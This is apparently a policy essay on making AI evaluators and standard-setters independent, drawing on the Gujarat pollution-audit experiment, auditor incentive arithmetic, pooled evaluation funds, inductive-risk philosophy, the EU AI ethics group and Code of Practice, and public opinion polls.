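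Accreditation doesn't obviously solve the problem. Developers of carbon-offset projects, which sell credits for emissions they claim to have prevented, hire auditors who need accreditation from a registry such as Verra. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) quotes the researcher Cynthia Giles as saying that it is "potentially fatal" for an auditor to reject a project. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) reports that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes the same two researchers' study of 95 Verra projects that earlier work had found to overstate their benefits significantly. They selected those projects because they were bad, so the sample can't show how often audits fail,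 but it does show that accredited auditors can approve many projects that overstate their benefits.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested a remedy for this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the more polluting plants have had to commission an environmental audit every year since 1996. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, with some safeguards. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Judging by the prices, these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably skipping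 some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the Board. Their sample was the 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed audits of this type. They randomly kept 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
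2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These were the "back-checks".
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

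Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported 7% of the plants over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have been inventing passing numbers that were high enough to look plausible. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

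The new system reduced that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new one. The improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which obscures the difference between the two. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. If the highest 1% of readings are capped,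 the reduction shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, and so little reason to clean up. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

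Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay had an effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

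There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to AI. A second team with the same equipment can measure a chimney's dust emissions again, but two competent teams testing whether a model helps with nerve agents could get different results because they phrased their requests differently, so a discrepancy wouldn't prove that either was lying. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants in the first year, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and few evaluators able to test their models. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it costs a lot to learn a client's business.

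The experiment also kept the government's pollution limits and changed only who measured compliance and on what terms. It is therefore strong evidence for independent auditing, but only indirect evidence that independent experts should write the standards.

### An auditor's incentives

A simple inequality shows why the old system failed. Suppose an auditor finds a violation and cares only about money. Honest reporting pays when

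p × L > q × V

where p is the chance of being caught if the auditor lies, L is the penalty for being caught, q is the chance of losing the client if the auditor tells the truth, and V is the value of that client's future fees.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor has ten clients, each paying the Gujarat average of 24,000 rupees a year and likely to stay for two more years. One of them is over the limit. If an honest report carries an 80% chance of losing that client, its expected cost is 0.8 × 48,000 = 38,400 rupees. If a false report carries a 2% chance of being struck off and losing all ten clients, its expected cost is 0.02 × 480,000 = 9,600 rupees, a quarter as much. (Both percentages are invented.) The honest report would cost less only if the chance of being struck off rose above 8%.

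Each of the Gujarat changes alters a term in the inequality:

| Change | Term it alters | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | q, the chance of losing the client | Falls from 80% to zero, because the plant can't replace the auditor |
| Central payment of 45,000 rupees | V, the future fees at the client's disposal | Falls to zero; the higher fee also raises L, the cost of being struck off, to 900,000 rupees |
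| Back-checks | p, the chance of being caught | Rises from 2% to as much as 20% |
| Accuracy pay | L, the penalty | Adds 17,500 rupees per audit for an auditor who drops from the top pay band to the bottom |

Once random assignment makes q zero, any penalty makes honesty more profitable, but the plant could still offer a bribe. At the old fee and with a 2% chance of being caught, a bribe of 10,000 rupees would be worth taking. Back-checks and the higher fee raise the expected penalty to 0.2 × 900,000 = 180,000 rupees, so the plant would have to offer more than four years' worth of audit fees. This is why Duflo and colleagues describe the changes as complementary.

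The penalty also has to be credible. If the Board struck off only one in five of the auditors it caught, back-checks at the old fee would give an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.2 × 480,000 = 19,200 rupees, and a plant free to choose its auditor could again make lying the better choice. In the first year of the actual experiment, nobody told the auditors what would happen if they failed a back-check. They may have feared being dropped from the scheme, and that was apparently enough to improve their reports.

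The inequality is harder to satisfy in a market with few clients. If an auditor has n equally valuable clients and loses them all when caught, honesty is more profitable only when p is greater than q/n. If q is 80%, p must exceed 8% with ten clients and about 27% with three. An AI evaluator that depends on contracts from three developers therefore needs much closer supervision than a Gujarati auditor with ten textile plants, and its errors are harder to detect. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) observe in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many existing assessors are small organisations and so vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

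### Who publishes

Even honest evaluators can mislead the public if the company chooses which results to publish. Suppose a model is unsafe, but any one competent evaluator has a 30% chance of missing the problem. A company that commissions five separate evaluations has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting at least one favourable report, which it can publish while keeping the others confidential. Changing who pays the evaluators wouldn't help if the company still decided what to release.

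Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement after every evaluation of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. The company and the body overseeing evaluators would receive the full report, which might contain trade secrets or details useful to a poisoner. The company could correct problems and dispute findings, but it couldn't suppress them, and unresolved disputes would stay on the record. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

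### Boards with a single sponsor

In late March 2019, Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of the members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

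Google dissolved the council to escape a dispute over its membership, not to punish it for a finding, since it had made none. Many critics welcomed the decision. But the council was not independent, however distinguished or strong-minded its members were, because Google had appointed them and could dismiss them all at any time. Members of any later council on the same terms would also have known that they could be dismissed.

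Meta made its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's decisions on their posts, more secure. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta funded the board through an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million over six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees on fixed terms must consent before any member's contract is ended. Meta therefore couldn't do what Google did in 2019, at least not quickly.

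The board still depends on Meta, because only Meta refills the trust. An irrevocable payment protects the board for as long as the money lasts, so its independence is greatest just after a payment and declines as the next one approaches. In the inequality, the chance of losing the client stays near zero for several years and then rises sharply. Members who wanted the board to survive would have reason to avoid displeasing Meta in the last year or two before a payment, even if Meta never threatened them.

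### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a harder case because a regulated industry pays a large part of its costs, yet it has earned trust. Founded in 1980, it studies the effects of air pollution with roughly equal funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the worldwide motor industry. Its example suggests that industry money alone does not destroy independence.

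Its best-known work concerns the Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on about 8,000 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this result when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

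Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which got access to the confidential records, checked the data against the original documents and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 the team reported almost the same increase in deaths. It also discovered that the association was stronger among people with less education. The institute had used money that came partly from carmakers to confirm a result that supported tighter pollution controls.

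Several features of the institute probably helped. Its two funders have different interests, and carmakers contribute as a group, so no single company can end the work by leaving. Kalkar and colleagues identify another safeguard in the separate research and review committees, which evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. On the definition used here, the institute is fairly independent of any one carmaker, although carmakers would have more leverage if they all withdrew. The Six Cities reanalysis is a single success, chosen because it is famous, so it can't show how the institute performs on average. But it refutes the claim that industry funding always makes a body's findings worthless.

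AI has no close equivalent. A similar institute would need a second funder about as large as the developers and with different interests, an obligation to publish, and the power to choose who checks a disputed result. It would also need developers' records, and developers might not hand them over as willingly as Harvard did.

### Where the staff come from

Changing who funds an organisation doesn't remove its staff's personal interests. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who used to work for AI companies may still own shares in them, often because they can't sell for a set period. An evaluator with $2 million of stock in her former employer would lose $100,000 if her report knocked 5% off the price. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they evaluated. That is harder to police, because an evaluator can hope for a job offer that nobody has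 mentioned.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. Disclosure is easy, but an evaluator who discloses shares in a company still owns them. Requiring her to sell them would work better where the company's rules allow it.

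If former developers had to wait out a two-year cooling-off period before auditing anyone, their knowledge of training methods and safeguards would be badly out of date by the time they started. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and already overlapping heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. A narrower rule might achieve most of the benefit. It would bar someone who has just left OpenAI from assessing OpenAI but let her assess Google straight away. It would be less effective against general sympathy for the industry or a grudge against a former competitor.

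### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose to separate payment from control by requiring companies to pay into a common fund. Their plan, which covers the licensed private testers known as independent verification organisations, works as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their models are likely to need.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations are qualified, and for what kind of work.
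3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified organisations to bid for each evaluation. Each bid contains a plan stating the methods and the access needed.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms compares the bids, looking at expertise, security and staffing before cost, and spreads the work among suitable bidders.
5. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as completing data collection. The result doesn't affect the payment, so an evaluator can't earn more by finding more failures either.

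The company can object that the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement. Companies and evaluators have no role in governing the administrator. Part of the money goes into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, responding to incidents and retesting. Neither the funders nor the original evaluator can veto that work.

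Most of the Gujarat changes have a counterpart here. The committee assigns evaluators, which replaces random assignment and reduces q. The fund replaces the central pool, and the reserve can pay for something like back-checks. The oversight body would also review a sample of evaluations, some chosen at random. There is no accuracy pay, which is sensible when nobody has a reliable true value to compare an AI evaluation with. Competitive selection is less protective than a lottery, because evaluators might still try to please the committee or guess what sort of plan it likes. But it lets the committee match the evaluator to the problem, which matters because an expert in cyberattacks might be useless for judging nerve agents.

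Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would need several organisations that don't yet exist. They propose housing the fund administrator within the oversight body, under separate governance, so the two would have to stay separate in practice. They also work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, a field that would gain from guaranteed funding. That is a reason to examine the costs carefully, but it doesn't weaken the argument about incentives.

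Unlike the earlier plan by Koivula and Tlaie, this one makes the payments compulsory. They proposed that leading companies voluntarily contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent non-profit. They put this at $10 million to $50 million for a large company, so a single contribution could match or exceed CAISI's reported annual budget. A voluntary fund protects the individual evaluator, but the fund itself depends on its largest contributors if three companies supply most of the money and any of them can leave.

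Both plans fund evaluations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026 and written by two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist, is stricter about funding the writing of standards. It would use only non-industry money for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and direct industry's money to shared testing tools. The stricter rule makes sense because a biased standard affects every evaluation that uses it, and repeating the test will only reproduce the bias. A second evaluator may catch the error in a biased evaluation, which misjudges only one model.

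### Political pressure

If industry money is too risky for standards, governments are the obvious alternative. The objection is that public funding only replaces commercial pressure with political pressure, and CAISI's recent history partly supports this. The centre doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but it has changed its name twice, and White House officials have been invited to help run it. This shows who could apply pressure, though it doesn't show that anyone altered a test result.

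India's new national rules make auditors more independent of the projects they audit but more dependent on the government. The 2025 notification from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change adopts random assignment, as in Gujarat, and bars auditors from having financial ties to the projects they audit. It also requires auditors to follow any directions the central government issues, gives the government power over their fees, and puts a committee of officials in charge of the scheme. If an auditor and a government official submit conflicting reports, the official's report prevails. This makes sense when the official is checking a careless auditor, but it is worrying when the polluter is a state-owned power station. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

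National security makes the problem worse for AI. An evaluation that finds a model can help make a weapon may itself need to be secret, which gives the government a legitimate reason to control publication, but also an excuse to hide embarrassing results. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a testing body could gradually become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies. Governments also buy AI systems and want their own countries' companies to succeed, so political and commercial pressure can reinforce each other.

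Commercial and political pressure call for partly different defences, and a body can have both. A fee fixed by law prevents companies from withholding money after a bad report, and means the body need not ask the legislature for its budget every year. Fixed terms make it harder for a minister to replace the leadership after an unwelcome finding. A duty to publish, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, limits ministers as well as companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators might do better outside government, where political shifts, funding restrictions and public-sector salary caps would affect it less. They concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and leave that problem to further research.

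Fees required by law don't end the bargaining either. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and no company can avoid a harsh review by refusing to pay. But Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the drug regulator negotiates its performance goals, including review times, with the industry. This gives the companies some influence over the review system, though not over individual reviews.

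A body that nobody could dismiss or defund would be free from both kinds of pressure, but nobody could correct it if its experts were lazy or wrong. Somebody therefore needs the power to remove them, and the law has to distinguish removal for incompetence or misconduct from removal for an inconvenient conclusion. A minister or a company will usually claim incompetence or misconduct. Requiring published reasons and a second party's consent, as Meta's trust does with its trustees, at least makes those grounds harder to fake.

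## What experts can settle and what they cannot

Even experts free from outside pressure may be the wrong people to answer a particular question. How often a safeguard fails is a factual question, but how often it should be allowed to fail is a value judgment, and technical training gives nobody more authority to make it than the potential victims have. Premise 4 in the argument for expert authorship, that independent experts would write better standards, is therefore easier to defend for measurements than for thresholds.

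A bill that Anthropic has floated in Congress raises both kinds of question. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a biological attack, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Evaluators could estimate whether a model meets that threshold, but no experiment could show that the threshold should be 50 deaths rather than 20 or 500.

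### How much evidence is enough

The obvious solution is to leave the facts to experts and the values to somebody else. According to the argument from inductive risk, nobody can separate the two completely, because deciding how much evidence is enough already means weighing the costs of error. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

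1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner pointed out that we would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

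A little arithmetic makes step 4 precise. Let p be the probability that a model is safe, A the cost of approving an unsafe model, and R the cost of holding back a safe one. Approval has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and holding the model back has an expected cost of p × R. Approval is the cheaper option when

p > A / (A + R)

If wrongly approving a system is nine times as bad as wrongly delaying it, the evaluator should be at least 90% sure the system is safe before approving it. If it is 99 times as bad, she should be at least 99% sure. Her tests can help her estimate how likely the system is to be safe, but she can't use them to determine how bad each mistake would be.

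The problem remains even after somebody has set the limit for the nerve agent test at one failure in 1,000 requests. If a model must refuse every test request to pass, a longer test rejects more models that exceed the limit, but also more that meet it.

| Requests in the test | Chance that a model exactly at the limit passes | Chance that a model ten times safer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5% | 26% |
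| 4,600 | 1% | 37% |
| 6,900 | 0.1% | 50% |

All three tests enforce the same limit. Choosing among them means deciding how many good models to delay to stop a bad one. A longer test that tolerated a few failures could reduce both kinds of error, but somebody would then have to decide whether that was worth the extra time and money.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that scientists face the same choice earlier, when they pick methods and decide what to record as evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling it harmless risks overlooking a poison. AI evaluators have borderline cases too. If a model refuses to give a recipe but names a useful solvent,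 the grader has to decide whether that counts as a refusal, and a handful of such decisions could determine whether the model passes. Both philosophers allowed values to affect how much evidence scientists demand, but not to serve as evidence for the conclusion a scientist prefers.

### Reporting without deciding

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on that. He noted that the same hypothesis can serve several purposes. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for pets, so the scientist testing the batch can't settle on a single judgment of how serious an error would be.

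Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a hypothesis as 95% probable means accepting another hypothesis, that 95% is the right figure, which could also be wrong. In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), Gregor Betz argued that scientists can avoid this difficulty by hedging their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. An evaluator might report that a model answered two of 3,000 listed requests under a strict definition of an answer, and five under a loose one. She can be as sure of that as of anything in ordinary life, so she doesn't need to weigh the consequences of error before reporting it. But hedging can make even a certain finding useless. A minister learns little from a report that a model could cause between zero and 10,000 deaths.

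Jeffrey and Betz give good advice for writing evaluation reports, but it is harder to apply to standards, because a standard needs a pass mark and a pass mark can't be hedged. Experts can still do most of the work by listing options, as in the table above, and explaining the likely drawbacks of each, so that somebody else can choose. The experts would still influence the result through the options they listed and the requests they put in the test, but publishing the results under several definitions would let others see how much those choices mattered.

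Experts can settle less in ethics standards. Suppose a company uses AI to recommend job applicants from two groups of 100 people, with 50 qualified applicants in the first group and 20 in the second. The system recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of those it recommends are qualified. These equal rates mean that it also recommends ten of the 50 unqualified people in the first group (20%) and four of the 80 in the second (5%), so an unqualified applicant is four times as likely to be recommended in the first group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the groups have different proportions of qualified people and the system makes mistakes. A standard therefore can't require all three rates to be equal across the groups, and mathematics can't determine which requirement it should give up.

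Standards committees tend to avoid value judgements. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, studied 436 AI ethics charters and interviewed members of the European committee JTC 21. She found that standards organisations were "playing it safe" with high-level texts that recycle the charters' principles. A vague standard leaves the value judgement to the company that applies it. Gornet instead recommends standards for particular uses, where the technology and context are specific enough for a standard to be definite.

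### The High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company employees among its 52 members, or 26 people from industry including lobby associations. Only four members were experts in ethics. The chairman sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, and that Access Now, one of the few civil society organisations in the group, also received money from technology companies. The group was closer to a negotiation between interested parties than to an independent expert body.

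The best-known dispute in the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group assigned Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. By Metzinger's account, the industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, contain neither the term "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Under them, developers should weigh tensions between principles and document the trade-offs.

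Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. She called the result a breakthrough and praised the group's diversity in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). Most public evidence about the negotiations therefore comes from participants who did not get what they wanted.

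The disagreement was partly philosophical. In *AI at the service of society*, slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) said there can be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off. A text that tells developers to document their trade-offs seems to assume that an acceptable one always exists, and knowing how facial recognition works doesn't settle which view is right.

In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and "deliberately vague", but also the best text in the world on the subject. He accused industry of "ethics washing", or prolonging ethical debate to postpone laws. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with passages that were later cut, agreed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

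The group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, but in June 2019 it recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The guidelines also influenced the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act bans social scoring, restricts police use of facial recognition, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It doesn't cover military AI, such as autonomous weapons. The European Parliament and national governments thus drew several of the red lines that the expert group had deleted.

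Industry wasn't responsible for every deletion. An early draft discussed the long-term danger that AI systems might become independent of human control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Google had picked for its short-lived ethics council, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. It was reduced to a footnote saying that many members considered such risks "unrealistic". Six years later, the EU's code of practice listed loss of control as one of four risks for developers to assess. Whether AI could escape human control is largely a factual question, and a panel with no company employees might also have got it wrong.

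### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is a better test of independent authorship, because academics and other outside experts chaired the drafting. The Commission's AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs after an open call, looking for expertise, independence from the model providers, and a balance of countries and genders. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, mostly by commenting on drafts and attending large online meetings.

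Model providers had better access. The Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that they would have to follow the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl criticised this in 2025 as a structural advantage for big technology companies. The chairs did need to ask providers whether a test was feasible, but a provider answering that question can easily start describing its own preferences instead.

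The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025, about two months late. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers must always assess. The third moved it to an optional list, leaving four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission, and Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. The final version kept the same four but told companies to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

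Independent experts could defend the shorter list on technical grounds, since methods for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks are better developed than methods for measuring its effect on discrimination across a continent. But leaving out a risk because it is hard to measure is also a judgement about priorities.

The Code also left the central value judgement to the developers. Each company defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and must justify the decision in writing. Companies must often involve outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The chairs were in a difficult position because nobody had elected them to decide how much risk Europeans should bear, and a code that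 companies refused to sign would have achieved little.

Most of the large companies did sign. The first list, in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act, but it signed the White House accord a year later.

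Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so a signatory can use it to show that it meets its legal obligations. Signing doesn't bring the full presumption of compliance that comes with a European standard, and a company that hasn't signed has to demonstrate compliance another way. On 2 August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluators now treat the Code as part of the existing rules. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the auditing institute AVERI cites the Code's requirement to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

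### Who counts as an expert

People who test frontier models often know the people who build them. Kalkar and colleagues quote a September 2026 analysis from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The Center also found that the two groups share "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks, and it warned of an ideological "monoculture".

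The groups that propose rules also share members. Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, both vice-chairs for the EU Code, co-wrote a 2026 paper on placing assessors inside developers. Their co-authors included Charnock and Tlaie, and Tlaie also co-wrote the plan for a voluntary evaluation fund. None of this is improper. A new field has few specialists, so they often work together. They may also agree because the evidence supports the same conclusions.

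Shared views are still a problem when several evaluators are supposed to check one another. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If they learned the same methods and have the same blind spot, the figure could be close to 30%. Changing who pays them would not fix this. Nobody has measured how similar evaluators' mistakes are, though researchers could do so by planting known flaws in a model and comparing what different teams find.

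Kalkar and colleagues want test teams to include not only people who can attack and measure a model, but also specialists in the field where it will be used and sometimes people from the affected community. One framework they cite calls for teams that include accessibility experts, disability rights advocates and people with disabilities, with trials in homes, workplaces and public spaces. A blind person who uses a screen reader every day has expertise in the ordinary sense, even without a university credential, and may notice within minutes that a correct answer is unusable.

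Affected people can also take part because the decision will affect them, but this reason calls for a different choice of person. A team looking for faults needs the most observant screen-reader user it can find, whereas a committee deciding which faults to tolerate needs someone whom other blind people accept as their representative. Both roles take time, and Gornet's interviews suggest that academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money for standards work, while large companies send teams. Inviting affected people without paying them a salary may therefore change little.

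Credentials are another difficulty. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the checking of AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* observes that lawyers, computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and industry practitioners all claim ethical expertise, which makes credible guidance hard to identify. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' proficiency, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts. This could work for factual skills, because an examiner can plant flaws and check whether the candidate finds them. It would work less well for ethics. An examiner could check whether a candidate understands the arguments about assisted dying, but couldn't mark the candidate's conclusion right or wrong without taking a side.

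### The democratic objection

If experts have no special authority on acceptable risk, the natural alternative is to leave the decision to people whom voters can remove. The British House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took this view in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It said that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with research and academic institutions informing them. The first of the ten gaps it found in British policy was the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and it also called for legal powers of access to models. Kalkar and colleagues similarly think private verifiers should apply criteria set by lawmakers and never decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation.

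Politicians' lack of AI expertise matters less if experts prepare the options and explain the consequences. A Californian voter in a focus group run by Fathom, an American non-profit, complained that "our legislators aren't AI experts", but legislators don't need to know how to train a model to decide whether stopping more bad models is worth delaying more good ones.

A greater worry is that elected bodies often avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable, as the EU's legislators did when they left "acceptable" risk undefined in the AI Act. Politicians have an incentive to avoid it because anyone who names an acceptable number of deaths will be criticized for it at the next election. An expert body could make the decision harder to avoid by publishing a specific question and a deadline, but it couldn't force an answer.

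Elections also give voters no say in decisions made abroad. The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. If the US Congress sets a threshold, people in Leeds will bear some of the risk without having voted for anyone who chose it. International expert panels can inform every government at once, but their members are also unelected.

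### Polls on who should set the rules

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate it.

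Independent experts usually do better in polls about trust, though the wording and the sponsor matter. Fathom, which published two of the relevant polls, campaigns for independent verification organisations, as its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* shows, and takes money from philanthropists but not corporations. For *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), Fathom asked 2,036 people how much they trusted various groups to ensure that AI is developed "with proper guardrails". The expert option was worded attractively: "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest". Fathom's *AI Governance* gives results from spring 2026. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three entities they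 most trusted to regulate AI. Its expert option specified people outside both government and the AI industry.

| Poll | Independent experts | AI or technology companies | Federal agencies | Elected officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | 56% | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | 71% | 61% | 51% | 37% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 (pick three) | 48% | 21% | 33% (a new agency) | No figure reported |

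Experts come first each time, but in Fathom's 2025 poll only 22% trusted them "a lot", compared with 20% for technology companies. That gap is too small to mean much, since the poll's margin of error was about two points.

Companies' ratings vary far more with the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in "the leaders of AI companies", compared with the 61% who trusted technology companies in Fathom's spring poll. Several AI security incidents became public between the two polls, which may explain some of the gap, but people may also think better of a company whose products they use than of its chief executive. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% said industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly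 to protect the public.

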